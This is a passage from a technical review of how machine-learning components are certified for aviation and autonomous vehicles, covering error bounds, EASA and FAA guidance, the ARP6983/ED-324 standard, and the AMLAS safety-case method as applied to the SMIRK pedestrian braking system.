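The assumption that the images are independent is a larger problem. Images from one landing share a runway, the weather and the light, so errors tend to occur together. A camera that records 30 images a second takes 18,445 in about ten minutes, perhaps during ten landings. Suppose the correlation between errors on any two images from the same landing is only 0.1. A standard correction for clustered samples divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per landing and ρ is the correlation. Here the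 divisor is about 185, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 100 independent images. With 100 samples, Hoeffding's margin is 0.14 instead of 0.01. An assessor therefore needs to know how many flights, runways and days the images came from.

The other approach is to calculate a bound from the training data and the complexity of the model, without a separate test set. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced it in 1971. Their measure of complexity, the VC dimension *d*, is the largest number of points that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way. EASA gives this version of the bound for *n* training examples:

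*G* < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*].

Suppose *d* is 1 million, which is modest for a vision network, and the developers have 1 million training images. The bound is then about √0.69, or 0.83, so it does not rule out an error rate of up to 83 per cent in service, even for a network that made no errors in training. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the developers would need more than 120 billion images.

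The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution of data and every network in the family, including those that have only memorised their training labels. The network that the developers trained may be much better than the worst case. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data, but it allows for sharper bounds in future.

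### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for the most difficult objectives. Airbus Protect, the French test laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues reported the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. They tried methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and using a neural network to replace the tables in a collision-avoidance system for drones.

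The team started its work on data with more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. None of the methods it tested could isolate even some of these factors. Most were designed for other purposes and gave only indirect information that experts had to interpret. The experiments on speech data produced nothing helpful. The team recommends combining several methods, using the operational design domain to guide data collection and the trained model's errors to help identify what data is missing.

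For moderately sized networks, some generalisation bounds were precise enough to give confidence that the networks would continue to perform as they did on the test set, but the bounds calculated for deep networks were inconclusive. A system that finds runways in camera images would normally use a deep network, so its developers would still depend on a large test set. Belkacem and colleagues also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on one could choose the worse network.

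They question what 95 per cent accuracy means if nobody knows how the other 5 per cent of cases are distributed. The same problem arose with the ship's exhaust network, whose errors were concentrated in warm water. For the landing system, errors spread evenly over many approaches would cause brief flickers that the tracking software might smooth out, but the same number concentrated at one airport could make the system useless there.

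Belkacem and colleagues found that developers can mostly verify only local robustness properties. A mathematical proof might show that small changes to one image cannot make the network fail to detect the runway, but the next image needs its own proof. Statistical tests are easier to apply to large networks, though no sample can cover all possible images. Field trials and expert judgement give less confidence, and Belkacem and colleagues would consider relying on them only for low-criticality applications. They recommend combining the methods for robustness too.

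### Objectives that applicants cannot fully check

These findings support the objection that applicants can check some of the concept paper's objectives only empirically and cannot check others at all. They can measure the miss rate in fog and count the images in each cell, but they cannot prove that a deep network is stable throughout its domain or show that the image set includes every background that matters.

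Aviation authorities accept test results for many other things, so relying on experiments is not in itself a weakness. It is more of a problem where EASA asks for coverage of the whole domain, which a finite number of tests cannot provide when the inputs are images. Two assessors could disagree about whether the same tests show that the applicant has met the objective.

EASA concedes that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives. It says the paper is meant to prepare for future uses, and that limits on criticality will keep aircraft safe in the meantime. It also accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective, and may then have to reduce the remaining risk by other means. Delseny and colleagues had similarly recommended an independent safeguard where a network's uncertainty is too large.

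That is a reasonable answer for level D, where a failure has only minor effects. It is less convincing for level C, which EASA also accepts and where a failure can injure people. An assessor at that level would have to judge how much missing evidence a safeguard can make up for. The worked examples do not help much, because EASA used them to test whether individual objectives were practical and did not require any example to meet the full set.

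### Rulemaking since 2025

The concept papers are guidance and have no legal force, but EASA can apply them to individual projects through certification review items, documents in which an authority and an applicant settle questions that the rules do not answer. The British regulator, the UK CAA, has also drawn on the concept papers. Its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* finds that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine-learning systems, and refers to EASA's framework.

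EASA is turning the guidance into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It planned generic rules and accepted means of compliance, adapted to each area of aviation. It expects industry standards, including the joint ARP6983/ED-324, to supply some of the detailed methods.

EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The specifications are meant for the areas of aviation that the act identifies, and EASA hopes to extend them to other areas later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA intended to limit criticality at first and to exclude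 continuous learning from safety-related systems, as it had in the concept paper.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft of the concept paper's third issue. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers level 3 systems, whose users may supervise remotely or not be present. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described the paper as the last planned under its current roadmap.

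In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur that September, EASA (2026) listed the November 2025 proposal and the draft concept paper among its recent work. It did not list a second proposal or any adopted specifications.

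## The joint aviation standard ARP6983/ED-324

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the industry standard that EASA expects to draw on. SAE, an engineering standards body based in the United States, calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, calls it ED-324. Their committees, SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114, have worked together since 2019. By 2021 they had more than 500 members, including people from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, EASA and the FAA. The standard was still a draft in early December 2026.

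A standard helps an applicant only if an authority accepts it as a means of compliance. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, told a mailing list of safety engineers that the committee was writing the standard to gain that acceptance. The precedent is DO-178C, which an international committee wrote and which both the FAA and EASA accept.

### The gap analysis of 2021

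The committee first compared machine learning with the existing standards for aircraft systems, software, electronic hardware and air traffic equipment. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (SAE International, 2021). According to AIN (2021), the document also surveys AI techniques, proposes uses in the air and on the ground, and sets out a staged plan for a new standard.

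SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA, attributes the gap in existing standards to three assumptions that machine learning breaks. The standards assume that engineers write down what they know as requirements or models, that people design software so that others can read and audit it, and that source code traces back to functional requirements.

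Many of the committee's concerns match those that Redman and colleagues raised a year earlier. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists another, which is that conventional systems receiving the network's output have to allow for the uncertainty in that output. This affects the safety analysis, the monitoring and the records kept for investigators.

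The committee also saw a problem with treating the training data as the specification, an idea that Delseny and colleagues had suggested. If a set of images defines what the component should do, nobody can show that the set is wrong, because there is nothing to compare it with. Developers therefore need some requirements that do not depend on the data, which the committee expects to come from the system level.

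### Where the network sits in the system

The draft adds a layer for machine learning between the standard for aircraft systems and the standards for software and hardware. It calls an ML component an "ML constituent". The component can contain more than one model, but engineers treat it as a single unit for assurance.

The component may contain several items, which are the separate pieces of software or hardware that existing standards cover, or it may be part of one item. For example, a helicopter might use a network to find people at sea in camera images. If the network runs on its own processor and separate software prepares the images, the component contains at least two items. But if a flight-planning program calls a small network for one calculation, the component is part of that program. In both cases, the manufacturer has to define the component's boundary, and everything outside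 it stays under the existing standards.

System engineers first decide what the component must do and how severe its failures would be. ML developers then refine these requirements into data requirements, which cover the sources, quality and size of the data sets, and model requirements, which include the type of model and its required performance. Developers also record derived requirements, which come from their own design decisions and do not trace directly to a system requirement.

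*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) applies an interim version of the draft to a network that detects objects from the air. The network's developers start from the system's operational design domain, use it to define the ML component's domain, and collect data accordingly.

Moving from one domain to the other takes engineering work, as the search helicopter shows. Suppose it has to search from heights of up to 300 metres. At 300 metres, a camera pointing straight down with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip 346 metres wide (2 × 300 × tan 30°). If the image is 4,000 pixels across, each pixel covers 8.7 centimetres, so a swimmer's head and shoulders, about half a metre wide, span about six pixels. The component's domain therefore has to include people only six pixels wide, and the data requirements have to specify enough images of them.

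Training may then show that the network needs ten pixels, which becomes a derived requirement. Each pixel can now cover at most 5 centimetres, so with the same camera the helicopter cannot search from higher than 173 metres. The ML developers cannot resolve this by themselves, so system and safety engineers have to decide whether to lower the search height or fit a longer lens.

### Data, training and checks

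Data management produces the usual training, validation and test sets, along with a description of how raw sensor readings are turned into inputs for the model. This processing is easy to get wrong because developers work on stored data while the aircraft works on a live stream. For example, developers might adjust every image by the average brightness of the whole flight, which the aircraft cannot do while it is still flying. The network would do well on the test set but receive differently prepared images in service. An assessor could catch the mistake by comparing the description with the software on board.

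Developers next choose the model's architecture and write requirements for the training, partly so that somebody else can repeat it. They select settings such as the number of layers, train the model, and may optimise it afterwards. They then describe the finished model in enough detail for others to implement it.

The standard uses "validation" and "verification" in their engineering senses. Developers validate the ML requirements by checking that they are correct and complete. They then verify the data sets, the processing description and the trained model against those requirements. Conventional engineers later take over again and check the installed component.

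The committee draws the lifecycle as a W, as EASA does, but did not intend to impose an order of work. A team may follow a V or work in short cycles, provided its outputs meet the objectives. The assurance level determines how many objectives apply and what evidence they require.

*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compares an early version of the lifecycle with seven other guidelines, including EASA's concept paper and guidance for cars and industry. Only three covered more than half of the committee's objectives for learning assurance. The comparison is useful for finding differences but is a poor measure of quality, because it scored guidelines against the committee's own list and gave them no credit for covering anything the committee had missed.

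### What the software and hardware teams receive

Developers hand over the trained model as one or more documents called ML Model Item Descriptions. The software and hardware teams build from these, so a list of layers and weights may not be enough, because even the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

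Real processors keep more digits, but one node in a large network may add thousands of products, and the aircraft's processor may add them in a different order from the training computer. The resulting rounding differences are usually tiny, though they can change the answer when a detection lies close to the threshold. The description therefore has to specify the arithmetic exactly, or someone has to set a tolerance for the difference.

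From this point, DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, apply unchanged. Programmers can trace their code to the description, much as they trace it to the trained network in the level D workflow of Dmitriev and colleagues. This restores traceability between the code and the model, but the link between the model's weights and the requirements still depends on test results.

Tools that translate the model also need attention. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which covers a neural-network processor design and its compiler, lists verifiable preservation of the model's meaning among the certification requirements such hardware will face.

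Each team can show that its own item matches the description it received, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that nobody can establish at the item level whether the implemented model is faithful to the trained one. Engineers have to check this after combining the items. In the helicopter, for example, the image software might output brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 while the network's processor requires a scale from 0 to 1. Each item could pass its own tests, but the component would still fail.

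An overall score is a poor test of fidelity. Suppose the trained model is right on 9,800 of 10,000 test images. After conversion, the installed version gets 30 of those 9,800 wrong but corrects 30 of the earlier mistakes. Its accuracy is still 98 per cent, although 60 answers have changed. If most of the new mistakes are missed swimmers and most of the corrected ones were false alarms, the installed version is more dangerous than the one the developers tested. Engineers need to compare the two versions' answers on each image as well as their overall scores.

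### What the first edition leaves out

The first edition covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples (supervised learning). Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for a level above C, or above the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

The standard also does not cover human factors or information security, which the committee is assessing in separate reports. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second edition.

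Within these limits, the committee treats an installed model as software, which is either correct or incorrect. Everyone expects the network to miss some swimmers, so in practice "correct" can only mean that the model meets the thresholds in its requirements, and a miss within the permitted rate is not a defect. This fits aviation practice, where software has no failure rate of its own. Safety engineers still have to show that the helicopter's search is acceptable at that miss rate.

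The slides go further and describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance" at set thresholds. This is true only if the thresholds separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. The York group made this point about neural networks twenty years ago.

### A moving publication date

In 2021 the committee hoped to publish the standard by mid-2023. According to SAE Update (2024), more than 140 members met in Brazil and online in December 2023 to work on draft 5B, after several years of resolving conflicting views. In 2024 *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected publication date.

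SAE's first ballot on the text ended on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened the draft to public comment on 1 August, as announced in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), until mid-September. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

That date also passed. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes strong agreement on the technical content and gives a target of the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's current page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. The standard had not appeared as of 5 December.

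The standard's first users will have to work without the supporting information and worked use cases, which EUROCAE does not expect to publish until the end of June 2027. The committee's study of reinforcement learning has the same target date.

### Europe writes guidance first

The delay is awkward for EASA, which cited the draft in its rule proposal of November 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues had already reported EASA's concern that the standard might not be ready in time for its rulemaking. They also report that EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft, deals with the whole path from requirements to the installed model, and reflects experience from a wide range of projects.

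*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the public comment period on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's strategy top-down because EASA set out its terms and objectives before approving applications. EASA already applies the concept paper to individual projects, so manufacturers have not had to wait for the final rules. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

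### The FAA learns from individual applications

The FAA started later. In *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pham (2024) traces its programme to 2022, when an advisory committee recommended that the agency begin work on AI assurance. The FAA created the post of chief scientific adviser on machine learning, which Pham holds. Staff began writing the roadmap in May 2023, and it came out in 2024.

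Under the roadmap, applicants use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate. The FAA wants to begin with frozen models in low-criticality uses and to gain experience from experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the designers.

However, according to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, traditional design assurance cannot reliably show that these systems are safe. The agency can hold both views if it keeps its equipment approval procedures but accepts new kinds of evidence within them. It uses issue papers for this, which are documents in which the FAA and an applicant settle how to show compliance on a point that existing guidance does not cover.

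Collins Aerospace tried this with a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose this function because its mistakes would do little harm. It is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network and its intended operating conditions, the data and training procedure, and the test results for accuracy and reliability. They then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its minimum standards for equipment. Although the network was only a small part of a larger program, the assurance required for it was not reduced.

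This is progress, since it shows that the FAA can agree on evidence for a neural network without new rules. It is also one of the easiest cases, because the network replaces an existing algorithm. Developers can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they like, as the developers of the collision-avoidance networks could with their table. The account also comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works.

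Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry panellist who said the FAA wants companies to help teach the regulator through incremental certification. This process is slow if what the FAA and one applicant learn isn't shared with others. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore ask both authorities to publish more detailed policy papers on common uses, so that later applicants know what to expect.

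### Six characteristics of a trained model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to base their requirements on. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the definitions. The last column of the table is an illustration and does not come from the Collins project.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for a cruise-level network |
|---|---|---|
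| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Differences from the altitudes given by the original algorithm |
| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Advice at normal aircraft weights, and the response to an impossible weight |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | An average difference of 150 feet on unused cases |
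| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | A margin of 6 feet on that average |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes slightly | Change in the advised altitude per degree of air temperature |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the modelling data | Cases for every range of weight, wind and temperature |

The margin of 6 feet assumes 10,000 independent test cases and a standard deviation of 300 feet. For 95 per cent confidence, it is 1.96 × 300/√10,000, or 5.9 feet. The margin applies only to the average, so one flight could still get advice that is off by 1,000 feet. An applicant would therefore need a separate limit on large errors.

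Two of the terms could cause trouble for a company that applies to both EASA and the FAA. In EASA's landing example, precision is the share of reported runways that are real, whereas the FAA uses the word for agreement with expected outputs. The FAA also reserves "unintended behaviour" for inputs outside the domain. For conventional software, the phrase is broader and would include a forgotten branch of code that mutes the landing-gear horn. The FAA classes a network's bad advice inside its domain as an error, which the applicant will find only if a test happens to reach it.

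### Process or finished product

The six characteristics all concern the model or its data. The FAA's objection to the joint standard follows from them. The agency worries that the committee has put too much weight on how developers work and too little on what the installed component does. The York group made a similar complaint about the nested-loop model.

The objection is a fair warning but exaggerates the difference. Developers who follow the draft still have to test the trained model against its performance requirements and show that the installed version preserves its performance. Those tests could produce many of the numbers the FAA wants. The FAA's numbers also need supporting process evidence, because only the developers' records can show that they did not tune the network to the test cases.

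The two authorities also agree on a good deal. Both start with frozen models and low criticality, accept that existing methods leave gaps, and have people on the joint committee. Bezzecchi and colleagues urge them to endorse the standard once it is published, recognise each other's findings under the existing US–European safety agreement, and run some certification projects together. Until then, they advise manufacturers to design ML components to meet whichever authority's requirement is stricter.

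They warn that certifying everything twice could make the technology too expensive to use. All three work for manufacturers that would pay for the duplication, so they have a financial interest. Still, the cost would matter most for small functions like the cruise-level adviser, whose benefits may not cover the cost of two approvals.

FAA-sponsored researchers have looked beyond the committee's limits. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work from 2021 to 2024, evaluates verification and validation methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses the FAA's three overarching properties to address level A, two levels above the highest the joint standard covers. It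 carries a notice that it is not FAA policy, so applicants with a level A network still have no accepted method.

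## AMLAS and the safety case built during training

The aviation schemes give applicants objectives to meet. Researchers at the University of York, where Kurd and Kelly had worked on rule-based networks, instead ask developers to build a safety case for an ML component while they train it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method for use in any industry, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version for a journal. The method mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service.

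Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's survey of the machine-learning lifecycle was the starting point for AMLAS. It identified four properties that data for safety-related components should have. In 2020, Picardi and colleagues published a set of reusable argument patterns. According to Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, these patterns later became AMLAS.

### Six stages, each ending in an argument

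An argument pattern is a template with blanks. The main claim in the first pattern is that a component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. The developers fill in the component's name and attach the documents that describe the component, the system and the environment. Every stage starts with such a pattern and ends with a completed argument.

| Stage | Inputs | Activities | Artefacts produced | Claim supported |
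|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decide which safety requirements fall to the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in its environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Translate them into measurable ones; check the translation by expert review or simulation | ML safety requirements; validation results | The translation keeps the original intent, and the model meets the result |
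| 3. Data management | ML safety requirements | Specify, generate and check the data | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the data came about; validation results | The data is sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | The model; a development log; internal test results | The way the developers built the model is sufficient |
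| 5. Verification | The model; ML safety requirements; verification data | Test independently, with mathematical proof where feasible | Verification results; a justification of the tests and data | The model meets each requirement on data new to its developers |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system, environment and computer | Check assumptions about the computer, test the installed component, plan monitoring | An assumptions log; a validation report; an integration test plan and results | The installed component still meets its safety requirements |

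The scoping claim depends on the arguments about requirements and deployment, and the requirements argument depends on the verification argument. The data and learning arguments give grounds for confidence in the data and the model. All of this assumes that safety engineers gave the component the right requirements, which the safety case for the whole system has to show.

### From a stop sign to a number

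Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car that must obey traffic signs. In the scoping stage, engineers work out what this requires of the network that finds signs in camera images. They might first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles by comparing it with a careful human driver. Dividing this number by the number of stop signs the car passes in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. As in Pai's example of airport signs, the engineers then work out how many frames the network must detect each sign in, and use the braking distance to set how far away detection must start.

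Under the three resulting requirements, the network must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in less than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

In the second stage, developers turn these into quantities they can measure on a model. AMLAS calls for at least a performance requirement, which sets a score, and a robustness requirement, which sets the conditions under which the model must maintain it. In the example, the score is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For a single type of sign, this is the area under a curve of precision against recall, which developers plot by varying the confidence threshold for reporting a sign. The model must maintain the score across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage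 to the sign.

This translation can lose part of the original requirements. Suppose a network finds 92 per cent of stop signs without a false alarm but never finds the other 8 per cent, however low the developers set the confidence threshold. Its average precision is 0.92 × 1 = 0.92, which passes, although the network falls short of the 95 per cent that the car needs. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that the chosen score satisfies all three original requirements. The developers could not show this for this network, but somebody has to think of the counterexample. Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 that relying too heavily on a single measure can lead to systems that pass their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways.

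### What the data has to be

The data requirements cover the four properties from the survey. Relevant data resembles what the component will receive in service. Complete data covers the range of conditions, accurate data has correct labels and measurements, and balanced data has enough examples of each class or group.

Hawkins and colleagues give examples of the harm that weak data can do. DeepMind trained a model to detect acute kidney failure on records that were 93.6 per cent male, although doctors would use it for women too. In a study of eye disease, a model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

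For the stop-sign network, completeness means having images of every combination of conditions that can occur. The ranges above give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some are impossible, such as strong sun glare in the dark. Paterson and colleagues then show how developers might defend an imperfect data set. The images come from a different camera, but one with the same resolution and comparable performance. They come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. An assessor could accept or reject each decision, but the argument would look just as complete if the synthetic rain did not resemble real rain.

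The developers keep two of the three data sets. They train and tune the model on the development data, which combines the usual training and validation sets, and compare finished candidates on the internal test data. A separate team holds the verification data and uses it only after the developers consider a model fit for release. This keeps repeated attempts from weakening verification the way they weaken the final test in the nested-loop model, at least until a model fails and returns to the developers.

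### Learning, verification and deployment

During the learning stage, developers record why they made each choice, such as starting from a network someone else trained for a truck. If several candidates meet every requirement, the developers pick the one that best balances missed signs against false alarms.

Paterson and colleagues want the verification team's data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. This is a good way to find faults, but it distorts the overall error rate, as extra hazy images would for the landing system.

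Mathematical proof can supplement the tests. With the DeepCert tool, the team can model fog as a disturbance of size ε and find how large ε can get before the network might misclassify a given image. In an illustrative plot, the network keeps its required score up to ε = 0.5. The developers must then argue that fog on the road stays below that level. Such proofs do not yet scale to many networks that industry uses.

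The deployment stage changed most between the two versions. In 2021 it included a log of the component's expected errors, so that designers of the surrounding system could prepare for them. The 2025 version has a log of assumptions about the computer, its software libraries and the inputs the component will receive in service, and gives much more weight to monitoring. Some monitoring happens while the component runs and may trigger a switch to a backup. The rest tracks slower changes that could make the original safety requirements wrong.

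### A brake for pedestrians

Borg and colleagues carried out the fullest public application of AMLAS, on a pedestrian emergency braking system called SMIRK that runs in a commercial driving simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and four companies built SMIRK. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first people other than its inventors to use AMLAS in full. They published the software, the data and all 34 documents that the 2021 guidance lists.

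SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. YOLOv5s, a network with about 7.5 million parameters, then uses the camera image to classify whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, a second network checks that the image is similar enough to the training data, and a few rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks, and it always brakes at full power.

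The team deliberately kept the operational design domain small. It covers driving at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The system-level requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In its hazard analysis, the team identified two ways the system could violate this requirement. It could miss a pedestrian, which may be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something harmless, which the team called ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver can do nothing about it. The team therefore set a requirement to recognise pedestrians and, to address ghost braking, a requirement to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data.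 It then derived numerical limits from these requirements, along with robustness requirements that the network must recognise people whatever their upright pose, size or appearance.

One of those limits requires SMIRK to recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and checked that SMIRK could achieve it and that the whole system worked with it. They did not derive it from an acceptable rate of harm, the method Pai used for the aircraft sign warning.

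### Three people in 200,000 images

The team generated all its data in the simulator. Eight human figures each went through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. Five geometric shapes, such as cones and pyramids, represented objects that should not trigger the brake.

The simulator's pictures vary little, so the team put different figures in each data set to avoid testing on near copies of the training images. The training data shows two men and a woman. The verification data shows another woman, a boy and a male construction worker. This makes the test harder and its results more trustworthy. However, the 208,884 verification images show only three different people, and the training data includes no children or construction workers.

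| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With the guard against unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

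The network alone fails the limit on false detections, but with the guard it passes. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. In the last row, SMIRK has two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of sequences, which is within the 3 per cent limit used in the results table but above the 1 per cent limit in the written requirement.

### The guard and the construction worker

The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers, here 1,024, and rebuilds the image from them. The rebuilt image is accurate for images like those in the training data and inaccurate for others. The reconstruction error is (1/*m*) Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ)², where *x*ⱼ are the *m* original pixel values and *x*′ⱼ are the rebuilt ones. When the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the image and leaves the braking to the driver.

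The team needed several attempts to make this work. When they fed in whole images, the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone. Cropping to the detected object and stretching the result to a standard shape worked best. The guard was still unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres.

On the verification data, the guard rejected every geometric shape. It also rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians that the first network had found, all of them within 50 metres. The published breakdown by group shows that 2,546 of these were of the man, and the only man in that data is the construction worker. The man, woman and boy went through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the 87,012 pedestrian images within 50 metres should show him. The guard alone therefore missed him in roughly 9 per cent of them, over the limit of 7 per cent. The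 overall rate is only 3.2 per cent because the guard rarely rejected the woman or the boy.

The paper's log of known errors covers children far away and partly hidden pedestrians, but not construction workers. Yet road workers are the pedestrians a driver is especially likely to meet in the carriageway on country roads. The effect could also be worse than 9 per cent suggests, because SMIRK keeps treating an object as unfamiliar after rejecting it once.

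The complete system did better. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit her at 58 km/h. The test still counts as a pass because the requirement is only to brake. SMIRK also passed when the team varied the numbers in these scenarios by up to 10 per cent, and it never braked for a shape. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample, the absence of any failure to brake would only rule out failure rates above about 6 per cent.

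### The verification argument in words

SMIRK's argument for the verification stage is short enough to set out in full:

- **Main claim:** the model meets its ML safety requirements.
  - The people who verified the model did not develop it. *Evidence:* the verification log. The company Infotiv led the verification, and Semcon led the development.
  - Testing is an appropriate method. *Justification:* formal proof is less mature for a network as complex as YOLOv5.
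  - The model meets the requirements on the verification data.
    - The test results show that it does. *Evidence:* the results.
    - The data is sufficient to test what the requirements intend. *Evidence:* the verification log.
    - The test platform represents the one in operation. *Evidence:* the verification log.

An assessor can see immediately that the claim about the data needs the most scrutiny. The argument depends mostly on this claim, and the supporting document explains how the team chose its tests but does not establish that three people are enough. Independence is well supported, and the claim about the platform is easy to support because SMIRK will only ever run in the simulator.

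Other gaps are harder to find. Borg and colleagues say their 25 scenarios cover every pair of values for the factors they varied. But six pedestrian figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. Only one scenario has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car. Anyone can check this because the team published everything, which few manufacturers would do.

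### What the team found hard

Even this minimal design domain led to a large safety case. Much of the difficulty was getting everyone to use terms the same way. The team counts a detection as false if the network's box overlaps the true one by less than half, so a pedestrian in a badly drawn box is a "false positive", even though braking for that pedestrian would be the right response. Newcomers found this baffling. Borg and colleagues recommend internal training on such terms, and reserve "ghost braking" for mistakes by the whole system.

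The simulator caused another problem because its roads contained only what the scripts put there, while real roads have many objects that are not pedestrians. The network could not tell people from shapes until the team added cylinders to the training data. How to specify such negative examples for synthetic data remains an open question. Telling pedestrians from shapes by radar was also suspiciously easy, since every pedestrian had one radar signature and every shape another.

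Industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so Borg and colleagues removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what. They accept that this weakens their work. The omission is awkward for a method that relies on traceable evidence, and a manufacturer seeking certification could not leave out such records.

### Applications since SMIRK

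The early stages of AMLAS have been tested most in medicine. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, software that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. According to Paterson and colleagues, the hard part was deciding which treatments were unsafe, which clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to do together.

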